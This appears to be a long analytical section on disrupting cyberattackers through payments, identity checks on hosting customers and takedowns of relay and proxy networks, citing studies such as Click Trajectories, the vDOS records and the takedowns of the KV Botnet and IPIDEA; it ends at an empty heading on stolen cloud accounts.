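Spammers, fraudsters and ransomware gangs collect money from buyers or victims. Every attacker, including a state agency that steals only documents, also has to pay suppliers for servers and domain names. Most of the evidence that payment is a good place to stop attackers concerns the money they collect. A shop that accepts cards needs a bank willing to have it as a customer, and few banks will take one that sells counterfeit pills. Someone paying online needs only a working card, which can be prepaid or stolen.

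### Following spam to the bank

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traced everything a spammer needed to turn an email into money. In October 2010, for example, a botnet sent an email advertising Viagra. A Russian registrar had sold the domain name in the link. The server that translated the name into an address was in China, the shop's server was in Brazil, and the payment page came from Turkey. The buyer's money went to Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

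Most spammers only did the advertising, for a commission of 30% to 50% of each sale. An organisation called an affiliate programme supplied the shop's design, took the payments and arranged delivery. One programme could have hundreds of spammers and thousands of domain names but needed only one or two banks.

The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and used software to visit the sites. They identified shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and sorted them into 45 programmes with 69,002 domain names. They then tried to buy from each major programme, attempting 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised and 56 were completed. They worked with the company that issued their prepaid Visa cards, so they could see which bank had requested the money.

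Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorised orders, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam. Azerigazbank alone accounted for over 60%. These percentages are shares of spam, not of sales. They also assume that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which the test orders confirmed with two exceptions.

Registrars were concentrated too, since one Russian company, NauNet, had sold almost 40% of the domain names. But spammers could replace domain names and servers more easily than merchant accounts, which let shops accept cards. They could buy domain names in bulk for under $1 each and rent a new server on demand. To get a new merchant account, they had to satisfy a bank, a card network and usually a payment processor, which took days or weeks. Some middlemen specialised in shops that ordinary banks refused, but the researchers found none that could provide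 an account in less than five days, and the shop could lose sales while it waited. Only two card networks, Visa and Mastercard, reached enough Western customers to be worth using.

Clayton, Moore and Christin warned that a small number of current suppliers does not prove that few are willing. Levchenko and colleagues partly tested this by continuing to place orders for four months. Many programmes kept the same bank. Those that switched nearly always went to another bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. But nobody was systematically closing accounts at the time, so most programmes had little reason to look further.

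The researchers proposed that American banks refuse certain online card payments to banks known to serve these shops. Investigators could identify a shop's new bank with a single test purchase, faster than the shop could open another account. The researchers expected direct pressure on the foreign banks to be slower, partly because the sales might be legal in those banks' countries.

### When brand owners had the accounts closed

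Makers of software and medicines instead complained to the card networks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, explains why a bank would listen. When someone buys online, the shop's bank asks the buyer's bank through the card network to approve the payment. The buyer can dispute the charge months later, and if the shop has disappeared by then, its bank bears the loss.

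Banks that accepted risky shops therefore charged them more. An ordinary shop might pay under 2% of each sale, while a risky one might pay a middleman 10% or more. The bank or middleman also commonly held back 10% of the shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days. If a complaint closed the account, the shop could lose all of that money, in many cases more than $1 million.

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules, classifying online pharmacies as high-risk and raising its fines for banks that broke them. Around the same time, brand owners agreed with payment companies on a faster way to complain. A brand owner bought something from a shop and sent the evidence to the card network, which identified the shop's bank and told it to act or face a fine. So a bank in Azerbaijan or Mauritius had a reason to act on an American trademark complaint even if its own government did not enforce the trademark.

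The researchers followed 40 affiliate programmes for over two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. They placed 429 successful orders and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the account named in the complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened to the next order after an account stopped appearing in their purchases.

| Next order | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
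| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No successful order | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

The complaints clearly forced programmes to change banks, but they did not stop the pharmacies from taking payments, since finding no working account was slightly less common after a complaint than without one. For software sellers, it was about twice as common after a complaint, but the 38% represents only six accounts.

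The better evidence about software comes from the sellers. In late November 2011, the programme OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for counterfeit software, and a week later someone reported that all the programmes had closed. That was an exaggeration, because the researchers could still buy from some. A major software maker had complained about every programme and then about each new account they opened, so a bank that took one of them on could expect trouble almost immediately.

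The collapse had another possible cause. Latvijas Krajbanka, one of the four banks that had handled most of the software payments, was caught up in a Baltic banking crisis at about the same time. The crisis might explain some of the disruption in November, but not why the sellers' later accounts kept failing. The sellers tried eleven new banks over the following months, many more than the three in the earlier study. Willing banks were therefore less rare than that study suggested, but few stayed willing once the complaints arrived.

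Two software programmes survived by removing the complaining company's products from their shops. This worked because the card networks' rules let only a brand's owner complain about its misuse, and the other software makers had not organised their own campaigns.

The pharmacies had more money and faced less systematic pressure, and McCoy and colleagues describe several ways in which they adapted:

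- They tried to keep out investigators by telephoning new customers or asking for a photo of an identity document. One spammer said that only about 10% of his orders were now going through.
- Some replaced brand names with the generic names of the drugs to avoid trademark complaints, although fewer customers would recognise them.
- Many disguised their payments. Every card payment carries a code for the type of goods, and close to 90% of pharmacy payments had the correct one in 2010. By 2012 nearly 70% had a false one, such as groceries or cosmetics.

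Disguised payments were riskier for the pharmacies because they broke the networks' rules no matter what the shop sold, so a bank could close the account without a complaint from a brand owner. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a car-rental agency in Spain. Other sellers offered PayPal or bitcoin, which by all accounts brought in too little to keep the business going.

Complaints in this study were not assigned to shops at random, and shops that recognised the researchers may have refused their orders. The data also cover only Visa and end in 2012. Still, these measures did more than raise the price of staying in business. A test purchase cost tens of dollars, and the seller could lose an account, its withheld revenue and weeks of sales. No takedown of hosts or domain names in the earlier studies did as much damage relative to its cost.

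### A DDoS-for-hire site loses PayPal

In 2015, researchers working with PayPal tested whether bitcoin could replace ordinary payments for booters, the websites that sell DDoS attacks. Karami, Park and McCoy had found that most booter customers preferred PayPal, and that just 2% of the people who signed up for Lizard Stresser, a booter that accepted only bitcoin, went on to pay.

The researchers posed as customers of nearly two dozen booters to identify their PayPal accounts, and PayPal closed the accounts and seized the balances. Krebs on Security reported that the share of booters still active fell from 70–80% to about 50% within a day or two, and eventually to about 10%. New PayPal accounts lasted an average of 3.5 days. More than half a dozen booters switched to bitcoin but lost many customers.

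The effect on one site is known in much more detail because a hacker stole the database of vDOS, a leading booter run by two young Israelis. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, reports that vDOS had earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. The stolen records cover the period before and after PayPal acted in the summer of 2015.

According to Krebs on Security (2017), which quotes the study, vDOS's monthly revenue rose to a peak of over $42,000 just before the action. In August, PayPal payments were $12,458, or 44%, below their average for the previous five months. Bitcoin payments rose by $6,360, or 71%, which replaced about half of the loss. In September the site earned $18,167 through other card processors, but most of them closed its accounts, probably once they learned what it sold. By June 2016 revenue from these processors had fallen to $1,700, and in July every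 payment was in bitcoin. Revenue in the last full month was just over $20,000.

After PayPal acted, attacks through vDOS fell from nearly 100,000 a month to under 60,000. The site had been growing until then, so a general decline in demand is unlikely to explain the drop. It's unclear from the records how many customers went to other booters, but most of those had lost PayPal too. The drop also lasted much longer than the one after the police seizures of December 2022, when attacks recovered within six weeks. Eleven months after PayPal acted, vDOS still had about half its peak revenue.

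Two findings limit what we can conclude from this about bitcoin. First, bitcoin income kept growing. The August figures imply that it was about $9,000 a month before PayPal acted and had roughly doubled by the following summer. Second, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy analysed the same database in *Undermining Cybercrime* and found that customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch to bitcoin. The growth therefore probably came mainly from other customers, and a booter starting today would find many more people who already own cryptocurrency.

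vDOS also remained profitable, because it had almost no costs. Its owners may not even have lost half their income. An anonymous commenter on the Krebs on Security article claimed that PayPal had been closing booters' accounts for years and that less than half of the money ever reached the owners. Nobody has confirmed this, but the database apparently recorded what customers paid, not what the owners managed to withdraw. The 40% fall in attacks does not depend on how much income the owners lost, and it matters more to the victims.

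### How attackers paid for their servers

MaxiDed, a marketplace for servers, provides the best records of how attackers pay a supplier. Most of its customers rented servers on which it allowed abuse. Between 2011 and 2018 it offered 23 ways to pay. Customers never used three of them, MaxiDed dropped eight, and twelve were available when police closed it.

Customers paid MaxiDed $1,493,876 through WebMoney, an online payment service founded in Russia, $1,324,449 in bitcoin, and $577,118 through all other methods combined. WebMoney worked reliably almost from the start, while PayPal became much harder to use in 2015. MaxiDed restricted PayPal to certain customers and abandoned it in early 2018. Noroozian and colleagues think MaxiDed chose to impose the restriction because it feared that PayPal would act against it.

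Bitcoin became a major source of income for MaxiDed at the end of 2013, and MaxiDed added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017. Its total income from Bitcoin was about to overtake its total from WebMoney when police arrived. A ranking of payment methods in its database also showed a preference for cryptocurrency.

In the early years, WebMoney could probably have hurt the business badly by closing its account, since most customers used only one payment method. By 2017, customers had several other ways to pay. Bitcoin replaced ordinary payments much more successfully here than at vDOS, perhaps because people who rent servers for scanning or botnets know more about cryptocurrency than people who want to knock a gaming opponent offline. The people renting servers also had a stronger reason to hide who they were.

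A payment company can provide evidence against a customer even if it doesn't refuse their business. WebMoney gave Dutch police investigators records of one MaxiDed account for a ten-day period, and 17 of the 31 payments in MaxiDed's own database matched those records.

MaxiDed paid its own suppliers in more traditional ways. It paid merchants only through WebMoney and a service called Epayments, and paid hosting companies directly through WebMoney and PayPal. These payments came to about $3.1 million, but its customers had paid only about $2.1 million by methods other than bitcoin. At least $1 million must therefore have come from exchanging bitcoin for money its suppliers would accept, or from its owners' income from their file-sharing site. Noroozian and colleagues did not study the exchanges that would have converted the bitcoin.

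### Has cryptocurrency removed the chokepoint?

No company can refuse a bitcoin payment or close a bitcoin address. But someone who receives cryptocurrency usually wants to spend it, and that often means going through a business that can refuse them. Exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, have to identify their customers in the United States and the European Union. The issuer of a stablecoin, a token designed to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, can usually freeze the tokens held at any address. A US law passed in July 2025 requires the issuers it covers to be able to do this when lawfully ordered.

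The Russian exchange Garantex shows how much difference a freeze can make. The United States sanctioned it in April 2022, but it kept trading for almost three years. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its website and servers, and the US Justice Department announced that more than $26 million had been frozen. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, blocked the exchange's wallets, and Garantex suspended its services, including withdrawals. In August 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a successor, Grinex, saying that Garantex's people had created it and moved customers to it. Like the owners of the bulletproof host Aeza, Garantex's owners were able to continue within months, but Garantex's customers had also lost access to their money.

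A stablecoin issuer can freeze only the money still at an address when it acts. An attacker who expects a freeze can swap stablecoins within minutes for bitcoin, which nobody can freeze in the same way. Freezing therefore works best against large balances that stay in place, such as an exchange's reserves.

Criminals can also send coins through a mixer, which pools many people's coins and pays them out so that investigators can't easily tell whose are whose. Some mixers are online services with servers that police can seize. In November 2025 Swiss and German police closed one called Cryptomixer and seized bitcoin worth about €25 million. Tornado Cash is harder to close because it is a program that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger maintained by thousands of computers. The United States sanctioned it in 2022 and lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after an appeals court ruled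 in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The program kept running throughout. In August 2025 American prosecutors won a conviction against one of its developers, Roman Storm, for conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The conviction may discourage others from building mixers, but it can't shut down Tornado Cash.

Cryptocurrency's effect on the money attackers collect depends on who is paying. Booters and the shops in the spam studies lost business without cards or PayPal because their customers could give up on the purchase. Card payments came closer to meeting all three tests of a chokepoint than anything else attackers used, as long as somebody kept complaining about each new account. A company whose files a ransomware gang has locked can't give up so easily, and it may buy bitcoin for the first time to pay. Banks and card networks have little influence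 over that payment. The gang's difficulty comes afterwards, when it has to convert a large sum into spendable money and an exchange or issuer may stop it. This is a weaker chokepoint, because the gang can choose when and through which country to move the money.

Attackers' payments to suppliers are much harder to stop. The sums are small, and attackers spend them quickly, so there is rarely a balance worth freezing. Some attackers can also do without an exchange, as the GRU officers did when they paid with bitcoin they had mined. If one seller refuses cryptocurrency, another will accept it, and a buyer can use a prepaid or stolen card instead. Payment to suppliers therefore fails the first two tests.

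A supplier can still use payment to check identity by accepting only methods that identify the buyer, such as a transfer from a bank account in the buyer's own name. How much this helps depends on how many other suppliers also check identity. Pressure on the payments suppliers make themselves may achieve more. A marketplace like MaxiDed can take bitcoin from thousands of attackers, but as long as the hosting companies it rents from want ordinary money, it needs an exchange or payment service that will deal with it.

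## What do identity checks on server customers stop?

Besides requiring a working payment card, a hosting company can check customers' identities by texting a code to a phone, asking for a passport, or looking up a company in a public register. These checks give the host evidence about who is signing up, but not about what that person will do with the server. To pass them, an attacker only has to supply the evidence under any name the host will accept.

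Most hosts ask customers for little identifying information. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked the industry how it identified customers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, reports that the replies described no standard set of data, though sellers normally required an email address and a way to pay.

### What each check proves

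| Check | What a pass shows | What the host still doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email code | The applicant can read mail at that address | Who the applicant is |
| Phone code | The applicant saw one text message sent to that number | Whether the number is the applicant's own |
| Payment card | A bank issued the card, and the applicant has its details | Whether the card is stolen or prepaid |
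| Identity document | The document looks genuine, or the issuer confirms that it is | Whether the applicant is the person it names |
| Live selfie | A face like the one on the document appeared on camera | Whether software produced the face, and who will use the server |
| Company records | Somebody registered the company and named its officers | Whether those officers run it, and who its customers are |

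Email, phone and card checks mainly confirm that a message or a payment will get through. Hosts favour them because they are cheap and take the customer seconds. Checking an identity document costs more and is weaker than it looks, because criminals trade scans of stolen passports and a host that sees only a picture can't tell who has the original.

Adding a selfie check ties the account to a living person whom police could later question. To pass both checks, an attacker needs a convincing fake face or a real person willing to sit in front of the camera for each new identity. This matters most to attackers who constantly replace their accounts.

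All of these checks happen at sign-up. A customer who passes can later give someone else the password, and the host would have to notice from the logins that the user had changed.

### What a phone code costs

Of these checks, only phone codes have a well-documented market price. Vendors run banks of thousands of SIM cards, the chips that give phones their numbers, and sell the codes sent to those numbers. The buyer types the code into a sign-up page without having the SIM card.

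Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these codes in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025). They identified seventeen vendors, focused on the ten with the most traffic, and calculated the index from four of them at a time. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025.

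| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok and LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo identification rules, but their comparison doesn't separate the two. Russia also requires identification to buy a SIM card, yet its phone numbers are the cheapest in the table, so a rule that sellers can easily evade apparently does little to raise prices.

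Cheap verification codes often fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another worked more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Communications companies sell virtual numbers to businesses in bulk, but those numbers often carry data that identifies the company, and many platforms now block them. A number on a physical SIM card is much harder to tell apart from an ordinary customer's.

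Even with failures, fake accounts are cheap. At the average American price and a 21% success rate, a buyer who paid for every failed attempt would spend about $1.24 per working account. The Jerusalem Post quotes Roozenbeek calling the costs "absolutely trivial."

None of these averages is for a hosting company, unless Amazon's includes its cloud accounts. But one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so a code for a hosting account is unlikely to cost much more.

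The price matters more when an attacker needs more accounts. If the GRU officers had needed a Japanese phone code for each of 500 accounts, they would have paid about $2,500, a small part of their budget. A spammer who uses up 10,000 accounts would pay about $800 for Russian codes but more than $49,000 for Japanese ones, which could wipe out the profit from a cheap campaign.

The spammer would choose the Russian codes wherever a platform accepted them. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a code rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. Both apps tie accounts to visible phone numbers, so someone posing as a local voter needs a local number. The researchers found no link between elections and code prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account with a Russian number can post about an American election without most readers noticing the number.

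A host could use the same effect by requiring a number from the country in the customer's billing address. An attacker posing as a Japanese customer would have to pay the Japanese price for a number. But attackers could pose as customers from countries where numbers are cheaper, and the host would turn away some honest migrants and travellers.

Governments have also acted against the vendors. Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 the vendors had suspended sales of Russian codes, though those operating from Russia still sold codes for other countries. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the index could show whether British prices rise once the law takes effect.

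### People who lend their names

Document and selfie checks are harder to pass in bulk, but a real person can pass them on an attacker's behalf. Some of these people don't know what the account is for, and others are paid accomplices.

The clearest recent cases come from hiring. In November 2025, three American men pleaded guilty to letting overseas IT workers use their identities to get jobs at US companies. The US Justice Department linked the scheme to North Korea's efforts to raise money. The men kept the employers' laptops in their homes, and two of them took drug tests in the workers' place. One of the three, a soldier at the time, received more than $51,000, and the other two received less than $5,000 each.

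Employers usually ask for much more than hosting companies do, and these fronts still passed their checks. A host that demanded a passport and a selfie would probably have stopped the GRU's "Carrie Feehan" of New York, an invented buyer with no papers, but it would not have stopped a real New Yorker the officers had paid to sign up.

Fronts have drawbacks for attackers that phone codes don't. An attacker has to find, pay and trust them, and police can arrest them and ask who hired them. But hosting companies don't normally compare customer lists, so one willing person can open accounts at many of them. A company can also serve as a front. A check of company records alone would have found that Hypercore, the British front for the host Aeza, was a properly registered business.

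### The American plan

President Trump's executive order of January 2021 called for a rule to make these checks compulsory. The Commerce Department asked for comments that September and received 21. President Biden added duties in an October 2023 order on AI, and Commerce published a proposed rule to implement both orders on 29 January 2024.

The proposal would cover Americans and American companies that rent out computing power on which customers can run their own software, including VPSs, whole physical machines and free trials. It would also cover services that relay traffic, such as proxies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that Commerce expected the rule to affect about 25 core providers directly, and that its upper estimate included almost 2,000 resellers.

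AGORA's database of AI laws and policies includes the text of a proposed US rule on identity checks for cloud customers, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A provider would first have to find out whether the applicant is a US person, which includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the United States. It would have to do the same for each beneficial owner, meaning an individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it. The rule would not apply to the account if the applicant and all its beneficial owners are US persons.

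Providers would collect much the same data on foreign customers as under the 2021 order, including contact details, means of payment and login addresses, but not national identification numbers. They would also ask where the customer planned to use the server and keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

The proposal would let each provider write its own procedure for checking identity, using documents, other evidence or both, as long as the provider could form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Checks could therefore range from a serious document check to a quick search of a commercial database, and the proposal would not require a passport or a selfie. Each provider would also have to decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close an account that it could not verify.

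An attacker could most easily avoid the checks by claiming to be American, as the GRU officers did with false names and addresses. The proposal requires "reasonable due diligence" on such claims. To do this properly, a provider would have to check its American customers too.

Commerce could also impose what the 2021 order calls special measures. If it found that a foreign person had a pattern of hacking from American servers, or of reselling them to hackers, it could ban or restrict that person's accounts. It could do the same to customers in a country where such abuse was widespread. Companies that broke the rules could face civil or criminal penalties.

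### Objections and replies

Some commenters in 2021 argued that the checks would fail because skilled attackers know how to avoid them. The price of phone codes and the use of human fronts support this argument, though mostly for the weaker checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents American businesses, preferred programmes that look for abuse on a provider's servers. Amazon found the Russian group APT29 in 2025 by recognising its servers and domains, without relying on an identity check. The Commerce Department partly accepted the case for such programmes, since its proposal would exempt a company with a good enough one from verifying identities.

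A small host can't employ investigators as Amazon does, so it might have to rely on identity checks. These also cost money, and the Chamber wanted Commerce to assess the cost to small businesses. Commerce acknowledged that some providers would face compliance costs and replied that the requirements would vary with a company's size and risks. That flexibility drew a different objection from the i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of hosting and other internet infrastructure companies, which said the proposal gave too little guidance on what a "risk-based" programme would have to include. Without that guidance, a small host could be penalised for a check it thought was adequate.

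Others warned that foreign customers would move to sellers outside the United States. Spammers moved elsewhere when China tightened its rules for .cn domain names, and total spam did not fall. A rule for American servers could still achieve more than the Chinese rules did, because attackers value servers close to American targets. But honest foreign customers would also face the paperwork, and some would have no particular reason to stay.

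The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, supported the rule's aim but objected on privacy grounds in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. CDT pointed out that American users would have to prove they were American. It also argued that keeping so much data on foreign users for so long conflicted with good practice and possibly with European privacy law. The records would include the time of every login. Copies of identity documents also attract thieves.

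The proposal only partly addresses this. It would bar providers from sharing the records except where the law allowed it, and require safeguards such as encryption. It would also let them verify customers without collecting documents. Supporters can add that hosts already hold card details and login addresses for many customers, but that argument is weaker for people, such as dissidents, who had been able to rent a server without giving their real names.

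CDT's strongest legal objection was to a different part of the proposal, which would have required providers to tell Commerce when a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. CDT argued that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, forbids providers from handing over such customer details without a subpoena or other legal process.

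### What is left of the plan

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) shows that Commerce still had the rule on its agenda in December 2024. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. He left his own 2021 order in place, and a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) still lists it under the national emergency over foreign hacking. Digital Policy Alert's regulatory tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, records nothing after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024. No final rule seems to have followed by late 2026, so American hosts largely choose their own checks.

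Commerce could still complete the proposed checks on a provider's own foreign customers and the special measures, because both rest on the 2021 order. The duties to report AI training and to make foreign resellers check their customers came from Biden's order, which was revoked. The reseller duty would have addressed one of the main ways that attackers hide from a provider. The 2021 order mentions sub-lessees, which might give Commerce another basis for a reseller rule.

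Commerce did introduce customer checks for a different market in November 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes an export rule meant to keep Chinese and certain other foreign companies from renting large amounts of AI computing power abroad.

### India's rules and the companies that left

India has required identity checks since 2022. That April its national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and sellers of VPSs and VPNs to record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers. They must also record why the customer wants the service, which internet addresses the customer gets and, for a company, who owns it. Sellers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The rules cover Indian customers as well as foreigners,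 so a buyer can't avoid them by claiming to be Indian. As in the American proposal, sellers have considerable freedom in how they validate the details.

Several large VPN companies removed their servers from India rather than comply. ExpressVPN announced its withdrawal in June 2022, Surfshark and NordVPN soon after, and Proton VPN in September. These companies promise customers that they keep no logs, and complying would have undermined that promise. Some continued to offer Indian internet addresses from servers in other countries, including Singapore, so customers could still appear to be in India without going through the checks.

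The big cloud companies stayed. They already had billing records for most customers, and Indian businesses want servers nearby. The sellers that left were therefore those whose customers, both ordinary people and criminals, most valued anonymity. There seems to be no published study of whether attacks from Indian servers fell, or whether attackers rented elsewhere. The smaller supply of anonymous services within India might have inconvenienced attackers somewhat, but we can't tell how much from the withdrawals.

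### Funnull and the customer's customers

A cloud company's identity checks cover only the account holder, who may be renting for somebody else. On 29 May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull Technology, a company in the Philippines, and its Chinese administrator, Liu Lizhi. According to the department's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies around the world and sold them to criminals.

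Most of the criminals' websites were fake investment platforms. The scammers befriended people online, persuaded them to invest in cryptocurrency on these sites, and disappeared once the victims could not or would not pay any more. Treasury linked Funnull to most of the sites of this kind reported to the FBI. American victims reported losing more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each. Funnull also supplied website designs and used software to generate large numbers of domain names, so customers could switch to a new domain name and IP address when a provider tried to remove a site.

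Like other resellers, Funnull hid its customers from the companies it rented from. It also gave its customers IP addresses belonging to well-known clouds. In January, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) had reported that Funnull catered to criminals who wanted to route their traffic through American clouds.

Which check might have stopped Funnull depends on how it got its accounts. Amazon said in January 2025 that it had suspended the accounts it knew to be linked to Funnull, and that the people behind them had obtained Amazon's servers by fraud and never paid. If so, stronger checks at sign-up would have made each account harder to get. But Funnull would have passed a check of company records at any provider that sold to it openly. To stop Funnull, that provider would have needed to know who Funnull's customers were, which was the aim of the reseller duty in the American proposal.

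Even that duty would have relied on Funnull to check its own customers honestly. A company that designs websites for scammers would probably have kept false records or none, although a provider that asked to see them would have had a reason to close the account. The sanctions gave American providers a simpler reason to refuse Funnull's business, but as with First VPN, they still have to recognise the company when it uses a new name. They may do so sooner from complaints about the websites than from the documents it submits.

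## What do attackers use when no one will sell to them?

An attacker who can't rent a machine can break into one. Most hacking groups linked to China now route their attacks through networks of hacked devices instead of servers they acquire themselves, according to *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued with agencies from nine other countries. Other attackers steal cloud accounts, or access to AI models that run on a provider's machines. In each case the real owner has already passed the seller's checks, so those checks don't stop the thief.

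### Relay networks of hacked devices

A relay network passes an attacker's traffic through a chain of other people's devices, so the victim sees only the address of the last one. Most are home and small-office routers, along with cameras and video recorders. Many are so old that their makers no longer fix security flaws. The last device is usually in the same region as the target, which makes the attacker look like a local broadband customer.

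Attackers still typically enter the network through a rented VPS. But the company that rents it out is unlikely to hear from a victim, because the victim's complaint goes to the internet provider of whoever owns the last router the traffic passed through. Several groups may also share one network, and its devices change constantly, so the NCSC expects fixed blocklists to be less effective against these networks.

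American authorities have disrupted two of these networks. One was the KV Botnet, which the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon used to hide its intrusions into American energy, water and communications companies. In December 2023 the FBI, under court orders, deleted the malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked their contact with the devices that controlled them. The Justice Department warned in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* (January 2024) that restarting a router would undo the protection and leave it open to reinfection.

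The operators immediately tried to recover. According to *KV-botnet*, a report by the large American network operator Lumen, they contacted 3,045 devices between 8 and 11 December. About 2,100 of these were one type of NetGear firewall, roughly a third of all such firewalls on the internet. Only 630 of the 3,045 devices communicated with the operators' server on more than one day. Lumen also discarded traffic to the control servers, including a backup set, and by the end of January it could find no new control servers. In 2026 Lumen still described this part of the botnet as largely defunct.

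A second part, called JDY, did come back. It searches the internet for vulnerable machines, and most of the addresses it scanned belonged to the US military and associated organisations. JDY shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by mid-January 2024, but had more than 1,500 again in 2026. Its operators therefore replaced about 850 lost devices within two and a half years. JDY once consisted of two Cisco router models and now includes devices from at least seven manufacturers. Lumen suspects that the FBI did not target JDY, so its recovery doesn't show that the operators reinfected the routers that the FBI cleaned.

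The security company SecurityScorecard claimed later in 2024 that Volt Typhoon had rebuilt the botnet, but the reported evidence is weak. The connections it cited, as quoted by Cyber Daily, date from 1 December 2023 to 7 January 2024, around the time of the FBI operation. The Hacker News (2024) had covered the company's findings on the botnet months before the claim.

The other network, Raptor Train, was much larger. In September 2024 the FBI took over its control servers and used them to send disabling commands to the malware. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* reports that the network had more than 200,000 devices and that a DDoS attack on the FBI's systems failed to stop the operation. Raptor Train belonged to Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing, which had built a web application where customers could log in and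 control infected devices. Even a network of infected devices can therefore have a seller, though one that American courts can't easily reach.

According to the FBI figures in Biometric Update's *Chinese hacking compromised hundreds of thousands of devices containing personal PII*, the malware had infected more than 1.2 million devices in total. That is about six times the size the Justice Department gave for the network, which suggests that the operators kept losing devices and infecting new ones. It is unclear whether they rebuilt the network after September 2024.

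### Google acts against proxy sellers

Attackers who lack the skill to hack thousands of routers can pay residential proxy companies to send their traffic through household internet addresses. These companies get the addresses from devices sold with malware already installed and from apps that contain hidden proxy code. Some apps openly pay people to share their "unused bandwidth".

On 28 January 2026 Google announced action against IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks (Reuters, *Google disrupts large residential proxy network*, 2026). It went to court to seize the domain names that IPIDEA used for marketing and for controlling devices, and made Android's built-in protection remove apps containing IPIDEA's code, according to TechRadar. Google had seen more than 550 threat groups use IPIDEA's addresses in a single week that month, including groups from China, North Korea,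 Iran and Russia (Help Net Security, *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*). IPIDEA sold through more than a dozen brands. Dubois's *Google Disrupts 10+ IPIDEA-Related Chinese Proxy Providers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the action would remove over nine million devices from its network.

Google claimed to have cut the number of available devices by millions. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* argues that the action removed one storefront but left the infrastructure in place. IPinfo sells proxy detection, so it has a reason to stress that the problem remains. But Google (2026) itself acknowledged in July that when proxy companies lose their own devices, they buy capacity from competitors and become resellers.

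By then Google was also acting against a second network, NetNut, together with the FBI and Lumen. Google estimated that NetNut had at least two million devices. In one week of June, it saw 316 threat groups using addresses it suspected were NetNut's. Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* counted about 1.2 million NetNut addresses an hour before the action. The number fell by 99.9% over roughly 60 hours and had not recovered when the count ended on 5 July. Yet 28% of the addresses that Layer3 Intel had seen on NetNut in the previous 30 days were still reachable through another seller, Bright Data. The figure doesn't show whether those households had moved to Bright Data or had been available through both sellers all along. Either way, an attacker who lost access through NetNut could have bought access to many of the same homes through Bright Data.

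Some attackers prefer to buy infrastructure even when they could hack devices instead. In 2026 Lumen described a supplier, possibly based in Nanjing, that provides relays to several Chinese espionage groups. It bought subscriptions to a commercial service that people in China use to get around censorship, rather than breaking into thousands of devices. The subscriptions gave it faster connections and mixed its customers' traffic with that of people streaming video. Lumen argues that removing a supplier that serves many groups would weaken several campaigns at once. There is reason to doubt this, because the supplier could probably subscribe to another proxy service.

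### Stolen cloud accounts

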